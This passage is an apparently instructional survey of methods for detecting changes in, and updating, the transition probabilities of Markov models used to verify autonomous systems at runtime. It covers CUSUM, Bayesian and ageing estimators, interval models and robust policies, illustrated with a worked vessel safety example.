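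The floor at zero prevents a long period at the old rate from delaying detection of a later change. Without it, 1,000 encounters at the old rate would take the score to about −51, and the score would need about 700 more encounters after the change to get back to zero. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024), Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that both the old and the new probabilities are known.

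After the change, the score rises by an average of 0.15 × 1.099 − 0.85 × 0.111 ≈ 0.070 per visit to N. This number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish the new rate from the old. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the expected delay as approximately the threshold divided by this divergence, which is about 100 visits for the vessel. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), false alarms are on average at least eʰ visits apart when the threshold is h.

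| Threshold | Expected delay, visits to N | Average gap between false alarms, visits to N |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43 | at least 20 |
| 5 | 71 | at least 150 |
| 7 | 100 | at least 1,100 |
| 9 | 128 | at least 8,100 |

Raising the threshold by 2 costs 28 more visits of delay and multiplies the guaranteed gap by more than seven.

The bound is very cautious for this vessel. A closer approximation, which allows for the score overshooting the threshold, gives an average gap of more than 30,000 visits at threshold 7. Lowering the threshold to about 3.6 would reduce the gap to roughly 1,100 visits and halve the delay. Engineers can find such thresholds by simulation, as *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) does to judge the accuracy of several threshold formulas.

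A delay of 100 visits includes about 15 losses of safe distance at the new rate, ten more than at the old rate. It also lasts about 215 voyages, which may take a single vessel months. A fleet of 50 that pools its records and makes one voyage per vessel per day needs just over four days.

Smaller changes are much harder to detect. The score rises on average only if p is above about 0.092. At p = 0.07 the vessel already violates its bound of 0.03, but the score tends to fall, so only an unlucky run of failures would set off the alarm. If engineers instead tuned the test to 0.07 and kept the same threshold, the expected delay would be about 1,900 visits, or nearly 4,000 voyages.

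### When the new probability is unknown

In practice, nobody knows the new value of p in advance. A variant called the generalised likelihood ratio test estimates it by finding, for every possible time of change, the value that best fits the data since then. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that for high thresholds the test's worst-case delay is close to the best any test can achieve. The old value may also be uncertain, and successive observations may depend on each other. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) presents a method that handles both difficulties and demonstrates it on a two-state Markov chain with unknown transition probabilities.

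Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking*, built a detector for interval models. Engineers give an initial range for each transition probability, and an estimator updates the range after every observation. The updated range normally keeps narrowing, but it begins to widen if the observed frequency leaves the initial range. The widening triggers a fuller analysis, which estimates when the change happened and gives the estimator a new range. Checking the width takes almost no computation, and the fuller analysis took less than a second in their tests.

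Zhao and colleagues tested the method on simulated transitions. In the scenarios below, the initial range was 0.2 to 0.4 and the true probability started at 0.3.

| Change in the true probability | Alarm | Estimated time of change |
|---|---|---|
| To 0.7 after observation 500 | at 690 | 504 |
| To 0.5 after observation 500 | at 976 | 492 |
| To 0.4 after observation 500 | none | – |
| To 0.7 from 500 to 600, then back | none | – |
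| To 0.7 after observation 100 | at 131 | 93 |

The trigger uses the average over all observations so far. After 500 observations at 0.3, it takes about 167 more at 0.7, or about 500 more at 0.5, to raise that average above 0.4. After 100 observations at 0.3, it takes about 33 more at 0.7.

A long uneventful record therefore delays the alarm. Suppose the vessel's engineers set the initial range for p at 0.03 to 0.08. If p jumps to 0.15 after 100 encounters, the average leaves the range about 43 encounters later. If p jumps after 1,000 encounters, the average takes about 430 more to leave the range. CUSUM's delay doesn't grow this way, because its statistic can't fall below zero.

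Limiting the method to the latest 500 observations let it detect the step to 0.4, at observation 924. A narrower initial range let it detect the start of the brief change. With both adjustments, it raised four false alarms while the true probability stayed constant.

Estimating when a change happened can let a system redo work affected before the alarm. Zhao and colleagues simulated an underwater vehicle whose sensor slowed from six readings a second to two after 300 seconds. The alarm came at 358 seconds, and the analysis dated the change to 299. According to the updated model, the vehicle was now taking too few accurate measurements. It could switch to another sensor configuration and also go back to survey the stretch it had covered in those 59 seconds. For records with several changes, *Nonparametric Multi Change Point Detection for Markov Chains via Adaptive Clustering* (2026) estimates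 how many changes there are and where they occur.

### Estimating risk when the state is hidden

All these tests require knowing when the vessel is near traffic. In a hidden Markov model, the state can't be observed directly, but each state produces observations with certain probabilities. A monitor uses the observations to calculate how likely each state is, then averages the risk over the states, weighted by their probabilities.

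Suppose the vessel's radar never reports traffic in clear water but misses nearby traffic one time in five. The vessel starts in clear water, and after one step it is still under way and the radar reports no traffic. Clear water has weight 0.7 × 1 and near traffic has weight 0.1 × 0.2, so the vessel is near traffic with probability 0.02/0.72, about 0.028. With p = 0.05, the risk of failure on the rest of the voyage is 0.026, slightly more than the 0.024 for a vessel known to be in clear water.

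*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces the transition probabilities with ranges, which gives an interval hidden Markov model. The monitor returns the highest risk that any model within the ranges assigns to the observations. If p can be from 0.04 to 0.07, the vessel's monitor returns 0.036 instead of 0.026 and warns that the bound of 0.03 may not hold.

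A monitor is "cautious" if its risk estimate is never below that of the ideal monitor, which makes the best possible estimate from the same observations. The interval monitor is provably cautious if the true model lies within its ranges. A cautious monitor can still underestimate the actual danger. If the radar misses a ship, the ideal monitor will rate the risk too low, and a cautious one may too.

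To learn the ranges, Skurka and colleagues sample runs of the system and narrow each range as data accumulate, using a method called linearly updating intervals. They then compute the lowest and highest risk for each of a set of test observations. If the average gap between the two is too large, the learner collects more runs in the parts of the model that cause it.

The experiments used simulations that included an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, two robots avoiding each other, and the board game snakes and ladders. They also tested two methods that learn a risk estimate from data without a model: regression, and a neural network combined with conformal prediction, a statistical technique for checking its estimates. On nearly every benchmark, the interval monitor missed fewer dangerous cases than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, and raised only modestly more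 false alarms. Both model-free methods were much less accurate, partly because the interval learner also received the system's states and possible transitions.

A hidden Markov model with single probabilities comes closer to the interval monitor's performance. In one robot benchmark, it underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases, though usually only slightly. In a benchmark with rarely visited regions, it sometimes rated high risks as low because its training data included too few examples, whereas the interval monitor's ranges stayed wide there. The interval monitor took about 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 2 for the hidden Markov model, but that is still fast enough for a vessel. Model size was a greater problem than speed. On an airport model with 10,760 states, all the methods gave results far from the ideal, and on one with 21,520 states, the experiment didn't finish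 within 12 hours.

### Combining monitors of several assumptions

A simpler approach checks the assumptions of a proof directly. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) proves that a delivery robot will never hit an obstacle while moving, provided that obstacles stay below an assumed top speed. A monitor compares their real speed with this limit and, if one exceeds it, signals the robot to enter a state from which it can brake safely.

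Most proofs need several assumptions, and a monitor can rarely establish any of them with certainty. In 2021 Ruchkin and colleagues proposed giving each assumption its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption holds. They adjust each monitor on test data, so that assumptions given a probability of 80% hold about 80% of the time, and then combine the estimates. If a proof needs two assumptions, the simplest way to combine their estimates is to multiply them, so two estimates of 90% give 81%.

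Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the assumptions are independent. If two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9, dependence matters little, because the probability that both hold must lie between 0.8 and 0.9. At 0.5 each, it can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and Ruchkin and colleagues warn against assuming that a low product is conservative. Backups are more sensitive to dependence. If the vessel needs only one of two cameras, and each works with probability 0.9, the probability that at least one works is 0.99 if they fail independently but 0.9 if they fail only together, as when fog blinds both.

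Ruchkin and colleagues tested the product on a simulated car climbing out of a valley and on an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. They scored how well the product and each single monitor separated safe from unsafe outcomes, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For the car, the product scored 0.78 and the single monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67. For the underwater vehicle, the product scored 0.82 and the single monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66.

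A proof's guarantee is also limited by how confident we are in its assumptions. If the vessel's manager is 90% confident in its table, the failure probability could be as high as 0.9 × 0.024 + 0.1, about 0.12, because the proof doesn't cover the 10% chance that the table is wrong. To keep this bound within 0.03, the manager would need to be at least 99.4% confident.

Later work includes the ODD in the calculation. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance built a Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities influence each other, that combines weather, lighting and speed with the uncertainties of the perception software and its data. During operation, the network uses current measurements to estimate how safely the software is working and how uncertain that estimate is. Unlike a simple product, such a network can represent fog as a shared cause of two camera failures.

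### Changes that the sensors do not record

A system may be able to detect a change that it can't measure directly by observing the change's effects. In the pipeline simulation by Ruchkin and colleagues, one of the vehicle's fins sometimes jammed and limited how sharply it could turn. No sensor reported the fin's position. A monitor compared the vehicle's recent motion with the equations assumed in the proof, and scored 0.68 at telling whether those equations held, not far above guessing.

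Skurka and colleagues tested what happens when some of the system's variables are withheld from the learner. Their proof that the learned ranges converge on the true probabilities doesn't apply in that case. In snakes and ladders, the interval monitor then underestimated the risk in a significant number of cases, though fewer than the model with single probabilities did.

Sometimes a failure is the first visible sign that the model no longer fits. When the vessel's sensors miss the half-submerged container, for example, the ODD monitor has no measurement to check and the camera image shows ordinary sea. At a probability of 0.002 per step, about 100 voyages pass on average before the vessel hits such an object or comes too close to one. The table rules out a direct transition from clear water to a loss of safe distance, so one reliable record of such a transition proves the table wrong.

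That record has to include the vessel's state just before the failure. If the log contains only the outcome of each voyage, the change appears as a rise in the failure rate from 0.024 to 0.034. A cumulative-sum test tuned to exactly this rise, with a threshold of 7, would need about 4,200 voyages to detect it, and the vessel would lose safe distance on about 140 of them. A log that includes the prior state is far better, but its accuracy depends on the radar. If the radar misses one nearby ship in five, a failure logged in clear water may have been an ordinary encounter with a ship the radar missed, so it takes several such records to justify adding a new transition to the model.

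## Updating transition probabilities from operating data

A log that records the vessel's state before each outcome can also be used to correct the table. The simplest correction sets p to the number of failures near traffic divided by the number of visits to N. After ten visits without a failure, this gives p = 0, and a model checker would then prove that the vessel can never lose its safe distance. Bayesian estimation avoids such abrupt changes by combining the records with an earlier estimate. In 2009, Epifani and colleagues applied it to running systems with a framework called KAMI (Keep Alive Models with Implementations).

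### Adding new counts to old ones

Because of the Markov property, engineers can learn each row of the table separately. Before any data arrive, they describe what they believe about a row with a Dirichlet distribution. It gives each possible set of probabilities p₁, …, pₘ for the row a density proportional to

```
p₁^(a₁−1) · p₂^(a₂−1) · … · pₘ^(aₘ−1)
```

The numbers a₁ to aₘ work like counts of transitions that the engineers have already seen. If the system then makes n₁ transitions to the first state, n₂ to the second and so on, the probability of those data is proportional to p₁^n₁ · … · pₘ^nₘ. Multiplying the prior density by this probability adds the exponents and gives another Dirichlet distribution, with counts a₁ + n₁ to aₘ + nₘ. The mean probability of each transition is its count divided by the total.

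Suppose the engineers' prior for the vessel is worth 100 visits to N with 5 failures, and the next 40 visits bring 6 failures. The new estimate is p = 11/140, about 0.079. The failure probability of a voyage becomes 0.079/2.079, or 0.038, so the vessel now violates its bound of 0.03. The same estimate can be written as a weighted average of the prior estimate p₀ and the observed frequency:

```
p = c₀/(c₀ + k) · p₀  +  k/(c₀ + k) · n/k
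  = 100/140 · 0.05    +  40/140 · 0.15
```

Here c₀ is the number of visits the prior is worth, k the number of new visits and n the failures among them. The choice of c₀ can decide the verdict:

| Prior worth | Estimate of p after 6 failures in 40 visits | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 visits | 0.130 | 0.061 |
| 100 visits | 0.079 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 visits | 0.054 | 0.026 |

Engineers who count 1,000 simulated encounters as 1,000 real ones would therefore see no violation. A weak prior can instead indicate a violation when there is none. Even when the prior counts as 100 visits, 4 failures in 40 visits push the estimate over the limit of 0.062, and a vessel whose true failure rate is still 0.05 has about a one in seven chance of recording at least that many.

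Epifani and colleagues tested KAMI in simulations of an online shop assembled from web services. The shop had to complete more than 80% of its transactions, keep login failures below 6%, and keep express-shipping failures for customers classed as big spenders below 3.5%. As data came in, the updated model represented the system increasingly well.

The medical service in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* illustrates how precise the estimates may have to be. Initially, 12% of analyses trigger an alarm and 4% of alarms fail, so the probability that an analysis leads to a failed alarm is about 0.0048. The requirement is that it not exceed 0.005. If the alarm's failure rate rises to 4.2%, the requirement is broken and the manager switches to another alarm provider. But it would take about 10,000 alarms to estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 0.2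 percentage points, which is the size of that rise.

### Old data after a sudden change

KAMI's rule suits a probability that stays constant but that the engineers estimated wrongly. It gives the first observation as much weight as the latest, so it works poorly when the probability changes over time.

Suppose p has been 0.05 for 1,000 visits to N, with 50 failures, and the prior is negligible compared with these data. If p then jumps to 0.15, another 100 visits with 15 failures bring the estimate to only 65/1,100, or 0.059. The failure probability computed from the model is still 0.029, which meets the requirement, while the true figure is 0.070. On average, the updated model reveals the violation only after about 135 visits, by which time the vessel has lost its safe distance about 20 times. With 10,000 visits on record before the change, the wait would be ten times as long. The cumulative-sum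 test would raise an alarm after about 100 visits, but it does not supply a new value for p.

*Estimation of non-stationary Markov Chain transition models* also finds that an estimator built on a Dirichlet prior responds slowly to changes. If the probability keeps moving back and forth, more data make the estimate worse. *Learning and Planning for Time-Varying MDPs Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2019) shows that such estimates of a periodic probability converge on its mean. If p alternates between 0.05 and 0.15 by season, with half of a vessel's encounters at each value, the estimate would end up at 0.10 all year.

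The 2019 paper also tried to remedy this with a sliding window, which counts only the most recent observations, but the estimates lagged behind. By the time the window held enough samples of a particular transition, that transition's probability had changed again.

### Giving older observations less weight

A window drops an observation all at once. Calinescu, Johnson and Rafiq (2011), in *Using Observation Ageing to Improve Markovian Model Learning in QoS Engineering*, let its weight shrink gradually instead:

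```
p = c₀/(c₀ + k) · p₀  +  k/(c₀ + k) · (Σ wₗ·xₗ) / (Σ wₗ)

wₗ = α^−(age of observation l)
```

The value xₗ is 1 if observation l was the transition in question and 0 otherwise. With α = 1, every weight is 1 and the rule is the same as KAMI's. With α = 1.01 and age measured in visits, each observation loses about 1% of its weight per visit. The manager can update the two sums from their previous values without storing past observations, so each step takes constant time and memory.

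The drawback of a larger α can be calculated for the vessel. Assume that p stays at 0.05 long enough for the prior to no longer matter, then jumps to 0.15. The third column gives the share of the time that the model would report a violation if p stayed at 0.05 instead.

| α per visit | Visits until the violation shows, on average | Time spent in false violation at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 126 | about 1% |
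| 1.002 | 63 | about 5% |
| 1.005 | 25 | about 14% |
| 1.01 | 13 | about 21% |

With ageing at α = 1.002, the estimate is as noisy as an unweighted average of 1,000 visits but reveals the jump in half the time, so ageing does more than trade noise for speed. However, the noise no longer decreases as the record grows, because the estimate always depends on roughly the same number of recent visits.

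Calinescu and his co-authors tested the rule on a workflow that calls 18 web services and is used in research on Graves' disease. The workflow had to succeed at least 95% of the time, which required one service to succeed at least 99.1% of the time. In the simulations, that service's success rate fell to 99.0% for a while and then recovered. With about one observation a second, ageing the observations with α = 1.001 per second revealed the fall sooner than weighting them equally. Equal weighting did not detect the fall at all when it was brief.

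These results look better than a single system's would, because Calinescu and colleagues averaged each curve over 100 simulated runs. In one run, chance alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.002, which is at least as large as the fall it was used to detect. A manager watching a single workflow would have seen the estimate cross the limit repeatedly without any change in the service. The researchers do warn that the estimate oscillates if α is too large, and they give a way to choose α so that a minimum number of recent observations contribute to the estimate.

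### Adjusting the ageing to the flow of data

A fixed α per second has different effects at different data rates. If observations arrive ten times a second, many recent ones still carry weight; if they arrive every few minutes, hardly any do. Calinescu, Rafiq and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Model Learning for Continual Verification of Non-Functional Properties*, therefore set α from the average time t between recent observations. They prove that, for a long record,

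```
P( |weighted average − true probability| ≥ ε )  ≤  1/(4ε²) · (αᵗ − 1)/(αᵗ + 1)
```

The engineers choose a tolerable error ε and a tolerable probability of exceeding it, and the manager computes the largest α that keeps the right-hand side below that probability. It also adjusts c₀ so that the estimate relies on the prior until there are enough observations to replace it.

They compared four methods on a component that normally succeeds 96% of the time. Its success rate fell to 87% for 8,000 seconds in each half of the experiment, and an alarm was supposed to go off whenever the estimated rate dropped below 95%. Observations arrived ten times a second in the first half and twice a second after that.

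| Method | Fall noticed (10 per second) | Recovery noticed | False alarms | Fall noticed (2 per second) | Recovery noticed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 570 s | never | 0 | – | – | – |
| Fixed α = 1.001 | 95 s | 2,110 s | 0 | 76 s | 2,149 s | 0 |
| Fixed α = 1.01 | 6 s | 217 s | 54 | 33 s | 239 s | 38 |
| Adaptive α | 26 s | 405 s | 0 | 128 s | 2,100 s | 0 |

The adaptive method was fast when data were plentiful, but it slowed down when data were scarce and then did no better than the slower fixed setting. In another test, a probability drifted over a simulated ten-hour working day while observations became less frequent. The estimate was off by more than 0.05 for 31,391 seconds with equal weights, 4,791 and 61 seconds with the two fixed settings, and 15 seconds with the adaptive method.

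Recovery takes much longer than detection because the alarm level is close to the normal rate. The estimate has to move only a ninth of the distance to set off the alarm, but eight-ninths of the way back to clear it. The vessel has the same asymmetry. If p returned from 0.15 to 0.05, the model would take about 17 times as many visits to meet the requirement again as it took to violate it. For a safety requirement, it is usually tolerable for the model to keep reporting a violation for a while after p has recovered.

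The proved bound is less useful for the vessel. To keep the error within the vessel's margin of about 0.012 (the gap between 0.05 and 0.062) with 95% probability, the formula requires ageing so slow that the estimate rests on the equivalent of 35,000 equally weighted visits. A jump to 0.15 would then take about 2,200 visits to show. The formula assumes the largest possible variance, and using the vessel's actual variance would cut both figures by about four-fifths. More fundamentally, the proof treats the probability as constant over the whole record, so the bound does not cover the error just after a jump.

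When the system stops using an option, ageing moves the option's estimate back towards its initial value. In a trial with a remote health service, the manager dropped an analysis provider that had begun to fail. As the failures lost weight, the estimate drifted back towards the provider's advertised success rate, and the manager eventually tried the provider again. The provider had recovered, but when the manager retried an alarm service, it was still unreliable. If the vessel gave up a risky manoeuvre, the same rule would make the manoeuvre look safe again simply because the vessel had not used it.

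The 2011 formula is still in use. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) applies it to a robot that helps people dress, updating the robot's model as a person's behavior changes.

### Filters that change their own speed

When observations arrive at regular intervals and the record is long, ageing amounts to a simple filter, a rule that smooths a noisy signal:

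```
new estimate = a · old estimate + (1 − a) · latest observation,   a = 1/α
```

Lowering a from near 1 makes the estimate respond faster but also makes it noisier. An adaptive filter changes its own settings as the data come in. Ideally, the vessel's filter would run at α = 1.001 in quiet periods, with false violations 1% of the time, and switch to 1.01 after a change.

*Lightweight Adaptive Filtering for Efficient Learning and Updating of Probabilistic Models* (Filieri, Grunske and Leva, 2015) presents a filter for updating Markov chains whose transition probabilities vary over time. Filieri and colleagues formally analyse whether the filter is stable, unbiased (right on average) and consistent (closer to the truth as data accumulate), and compare it experimentally with other methods. They report that it suppresses noise and adapts quickly, with very little computation.

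An adaptive filter still has to distinguish a real change from bad luck, using the same few failures as every other method. If it starts adapting faster after four failures in 40 visits, it will do so in about one in seven 40-visit stretches where nothing has changed, and its estimate will be noisy until it slows down again.

### Averaging over several models

Ageing and filtering both update the numbers in one model. After a run of failures, however, engineers may be unsure which model to update. Camilli, Mirandola and Scandurra (2022), in *Taming Model Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems Using Bayesian Model Averaging*, give the example of a rescue robot that keeps coming too close to obstacles. It may be driving too fast for its brakes, the light may be too poor to see small obstacles, or its sensors may be bad. Each explanation leads to a different prediction of the next violation, and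 choosing the most plausible one means ignoring the rest. Their method, TUNE, averages the predictions instead:

```
P(violation | data) = Σ P(violation | model i, data) · P(model i | data)
```

The weight P(model i | data) grows if model i predicted the data well and shrinks otherwise. TUNE's models are logistic regressions, which estimate the probability of a violation from conditions such as speed, smoke and light. Each candidate model uses a different subset of the conditions. The robot has nine conditions, which gives 512 candidates. For larger numbers, TUNE samples models at random instead of trying them all. If the averaged probability of a violation is high, TUNE searches for settings that reduce it at low cost. Camilli and colleagues report that the method was cost-effective in their robot experiments.

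In the vessel example, one model has p = 0.05 and another has p = 0.15, with initial weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The averaged failure probability is 0.029 before any data arrive. Six failures in 40 visits are about 17 times as likely under the second model, so its weight rises to 0.65 and the average to 0.054. The average is about as sensitive to noise as with the Dirichlet prior worth 100 visits. Four failures in 40 visits would raise it to 0.031, just over the limit.

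Averaging lags too, because its weights depend on the whole record. After 1,000 visits at the old rate, the second model has almost no weight left, and it takes about 700 visits at the new rate to regain it. The method also depends on having a good candidate. If the true value of p is 0.07, the data fit the model with 0.05 better than the one with 0.15, and the average settles at 0.024 instead of the true failure probability of 0.034. More data would only increase the manager's confidence in this wrong estimate. TUNE's candidates are less exposed to this problem because their coefficients are fitted to the data, but none of them can represent a cause missing from the list of conditions.

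### Working back from the whole system

All these methods need records of individual transitions, or at least a sensible prior for the transition probabilities, but an operator may know only how whole missions turned out. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) presents EPIK, a method that infers the model's transition probabilities from such knowledge. EPIK runs before deployment, and the distributions it produces can serve as priors for an estimator such as KAMI's.

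If only p is unknown for the vessel, then p = 2x/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of past voyages that ended in a loss of safe distance. If the probability n of meeting traffic is also unknown, the probability that a voyage fails is n·p/(0.2 + n·p), which depends only on the product n·p. A vessel that meets traffic with probability 0.1 and fails 5% of its encounters therefore has the same failure probability as one that meets traffic half as often and fails 10% of them. Average voyage length could distinguish the two, but the difference is small, at 5.4 steps for the first and 5.1 for the second.

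EPIK estimates several unknown transition probabilities by search. Its main example is a fruit-picking robot that moves into position, tries to pick, and after a failed attempt either tries again or gives up. Experts know from 200 earlier missions that the robot succeeds 80% of the time and takes 4.75 seconds on average. EPIK derives formulas for the success probability and mean time in terms of the unknown probabilities. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, then looks for distributions of the unknowns that reproduce what the experts know. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and keeps every candidate that no other beats on both properties. EPIK uses these candidates to calculate a property nobody has measured, such as the energy a mission needs.

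In a controlled test with one unknown, EPIK's means differed by less than 0.004 from the reference values of 4.584 seconds and 2.755 units of energy. With one unknown and two known properties, the total divergence was 0.08; with two or three unknowns, it was about 0.27. Gerasimou and Zhao found similar results for a foreign-exchange trading service. Two of the three search algorithms they tried performed equally well, and both clearly beat the third and a random search. Deriving the formulas took up to about eight minutes, after which each evaluation took milliseconds. When the experts' statements about success and duration contradicted each other, the divergence stayed high, so engineers can treat high divergence as a warning.

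The accuracy test took its reference values from the same model as the formulas, so it shows that the search can invert the model but doesn't show that the model describes a real robot. Gerasimou and Zhao say the results depend on a correct structure and accurate expert knowledge, and they accept that several solutions can fit. Three of the solutions for the robot put its average chance of trying again at 0.77, 0.83 and 0.85. As a prior, each counts for only about 10 to 14 observed decisions, so real records would soon outweigh it.

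### The error behind a single number

However the manager arrives at its estimate, it usually passes only the mean to the model checker and discards the uncertainty around it. Estimates of 11/140 and 1,100/14,000 therefore give the same failure probability, 0.038, and the same verdict. The Dirichlet distribution behind 11/140 puts p between about 0.04 and 0.13 with 95% probability, and gives the vessel about a one in four chance of still meeting its requirement.

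Gerasimou and Zhao point out that later verification steps propagate and compound such errors, to an extent that is unknown but probably significant. The effect depends on the model. On the four-state vessel, lowering the arrival probability from 0.2 to 0.199 changes the failure probability by only about 0.0001. On a long ocean passage, the vessel might arrive with probability 0.002 per step and meet traffic with probability 0.002, with p still at 0.05. Its failure probability is then 0.048. If the arrival probability is really 0.001, the failure probability is 0.091, so an error of 0.001 in the table causes an error of 0.043 in the result. The error grows this much because the passage lasts hundreds of steps and the vessel is exposed to traffic for nearly twice as long as the model assumes. If the table had given the arrival probability as a range from 0.001 to 0.002, the engineers would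 at least have seen that the failure probability could be as high as 0.091.

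## Interval models and robust policies

An interval Markov chain replaces each uncertain transition probability with a lower and an upper bound. An interval Markov decision process (MDP) does the same for a model with decisions, with separate bounds for each action. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) trace these models to formal verification and artificial intelligence, two fields that developed them under different names.

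For the four-state vessel, an interval model could look like this:

| From | to C | to N | to A | to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, clear water | 0.6–0.8 | 0.08–0.12 | 0.15–0.25 | 0 |
| N, near traffic | 0.93–0.96 | 0 | 0 | 0.04–0.07 |

An ordinary Markov chain belongs to this model if its probabilities lie within the ranges and each row adds up to 1. Impossible transitions keep a probability of zero, and every other range starts above zero, because the usual methods assume that the engineers know which transitions are possible.

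The failure probability now has a range too, from 0.013 to 0.053. If the model's intervals contain the real vessel's probabilities, the bound of 0.03 holds when the upper end of this range is at most 0.03 and fails when the lower end is above 0.03. Here the range extends to both sides of the bound, so the engineers need more data or a safer controller.

### The worst row in each step

Robust value iteration computes the upper end. It starts with a failure probability of 1 for X and 0 for the other states, then updates the values in repeated sweeps:

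```
new x_C = largest possible value of  c·x_C + n·x_N + a·0
new x_N = largest possible value of  p·1 + (1 − p)·x_C
```

Here c, n and a are the probabilities of staying in clear water, coming near traffic and arriving. In each sweep, the algorithm sets them to the worst-case values within their ranges that add up to 1.

The model checker finds the worst row in two steps. It first gives every transition its lowest probability. In the row for clear water, these add up to 0.6 + 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.83. It then distributes the remaining 0.17, starting with the most dangerous successor. Raising the chance of coming near traffic to its maximum of 0.12 uses 0.04. The other 0.13 raises the chance of staying in clear water to 0.73. Nothing is left for arrival, so it stays at 0.15.

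| Sweep | x_C | x_N |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.078 |
| Limit | 0.053 | 0.119 |

In a larger model, the ranking of successors by danger can change from one sweep to the next, so the checker sorts them again each time. To compute the lower end of the range, it reverses the order and assigns probability to the safest successor first.

Treating the rows one at a time keeps the work manageable, because 100 rows with just two extreme settings each would otherwise give 2¹⁰⁰ extreme tables to compare.

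A range for p can mean either that p has one fixed but unknown value or that it varies within the range from one encounter to the next. According to Suilen and colleagues, the worst case is the same under both readings if the ranges for different states and actions are independent. The bound of 0.053 therefore also covers a vessel whose p drifts between 0.04 and 0.07 over the year.

### Choosing actions with ranges

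A robust policy is the policy with the best worst case. It can differ from the policy that looks best on single estimates. Suppose the vessel can hold its course near traffic or slow down, and has much more experience with holding its course:

| Action near traffic | Estimate of p | Range for p | Failure probability, estimate | Failure probability, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 0.05 | 0.045–0.06 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
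| Slow down | 0.04 | 0.02–0.08 | 0.020 | 0.038 |

The robust policy keeps the vessel on its course because only that action provably meets the bound of 0.03. Based on the estimates alone, the vessel should slow down.

But a vessel following the robust policy never finds out whether slowing down is safer. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses two policies. The first, used to collect data, is an optimistic policy computed from the best value in every range, so it tries actions that might turn out well. It picks slowing down because so little is known about it. The second is the robust policy, which can be computed for use whenever data collection stops. This approach works well in a simulator, but at sea each experiment with an unfamiliar manoeuvre puts a real vessel at risk.

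### Ranges with a stated confidence

The standard way to turn counts into ranges is Hoeffding's inequality. If a state has N recorded visits, the range extends on both sides of the observed frequency by

```
half-width = √( ln(2/γ) / (2N) )
```

The number γ is the error rate. If the engineers collected the same amount of data many times, at most a share γ of the ranges would miss the true probability. This holds for any true value, as long as the observations are independent and the probability doesn't change.

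Suppose that 5% of the vessel's encounters have ended in a loss of safe distance, and γ is 0.05. Treating the clear-water row as exact gives these results:

| Visits to N | Range for p | Worst-case failure probability | The same with γ divided by five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.007–0.093 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | 0.036–0.064 | 0.031 | 0.032 |
| 20,000 | 0.040–0.060 | 0.029 | 0.0298 |

The last column matters when several probabilities are uncertain. Each range can be wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong can be as large as the sum of their error rates. The usual remedy, described in *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024), is to divide γ equally among all the transitions. The vessel has five uncertain ones, so each gets an error rate of 0.01, and all five ranges are then correct with a probability of at least 95%. Because γ appears inside a logarithm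 and a square root, the half-width grows slowly with the number of transitions, and even a million transitions only slightly more than double it.

This kind of result is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. If the interval model contains the true model with 95% confidence, the worst-case failure probability computed from it is an upper bound on the true failure probability with at least the same confidence. This applies to each check separately, so if a manager repeats the check after every voyage, the 95% confidence does not extend to all the checks together.

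Certifying the bound of 0.03 takes about 13,100 visits if p is the only uncertain number, and about 18,800 if γ is divided by five. If the clear-water row has ranges too, it takes about 31,000 visits, or 64,000 voyages. Fifty vessels each making one voyage a day would need three and a half years, and p would have to stay the same throughout.

Much of this wait is avoidable, because Hoeffding's formula does not use the observed frequency. It allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at a probability of one half, while an event with a probability near 5% varies much less. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) uses the Wilson score interval, which depends on the observed frequency. With that interval, the vessel needs about 1,700 visits if only p is uncertain and about 5,200 if all five transitions are. The fleet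 could then certify the bound in seven months. Meggendorfer and colleagues report that better intervals, combined with knowledge of the model's structure, reduced the number of samples by up to a factor of 100 in their experiments.

### Many environments instead of one

A range learned in one environment need not hold in another, and a drone may face different winds every day. Schnitzer and colleagues treat each day's conditions as a separate MDP with unknown probabilities, drawn from an unknown distribution. In their example, the drone must reach a target zone without hitting an obstacle.

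The researchers sampled 600 sets of conditions, using half to derive a robust policy and the other half to test it. For each of the 300 test sets, they simulated up to a million flights, learned an interval model and computed the policy's worst-case chance of success. The lowest result was 0.710, just under the true minimum of 0.711.

From this they concluded, with 99% confidence, that the policy's chance of success would fall below 0.710 in at most 2.7% of new conditions. When they drew 1,000 new sets, it fell below 0.710 in 0.3% of them. Ignoring the five worst test sets raises the certified chance of success, but it also raises the 2.7% limit to 5.2%.

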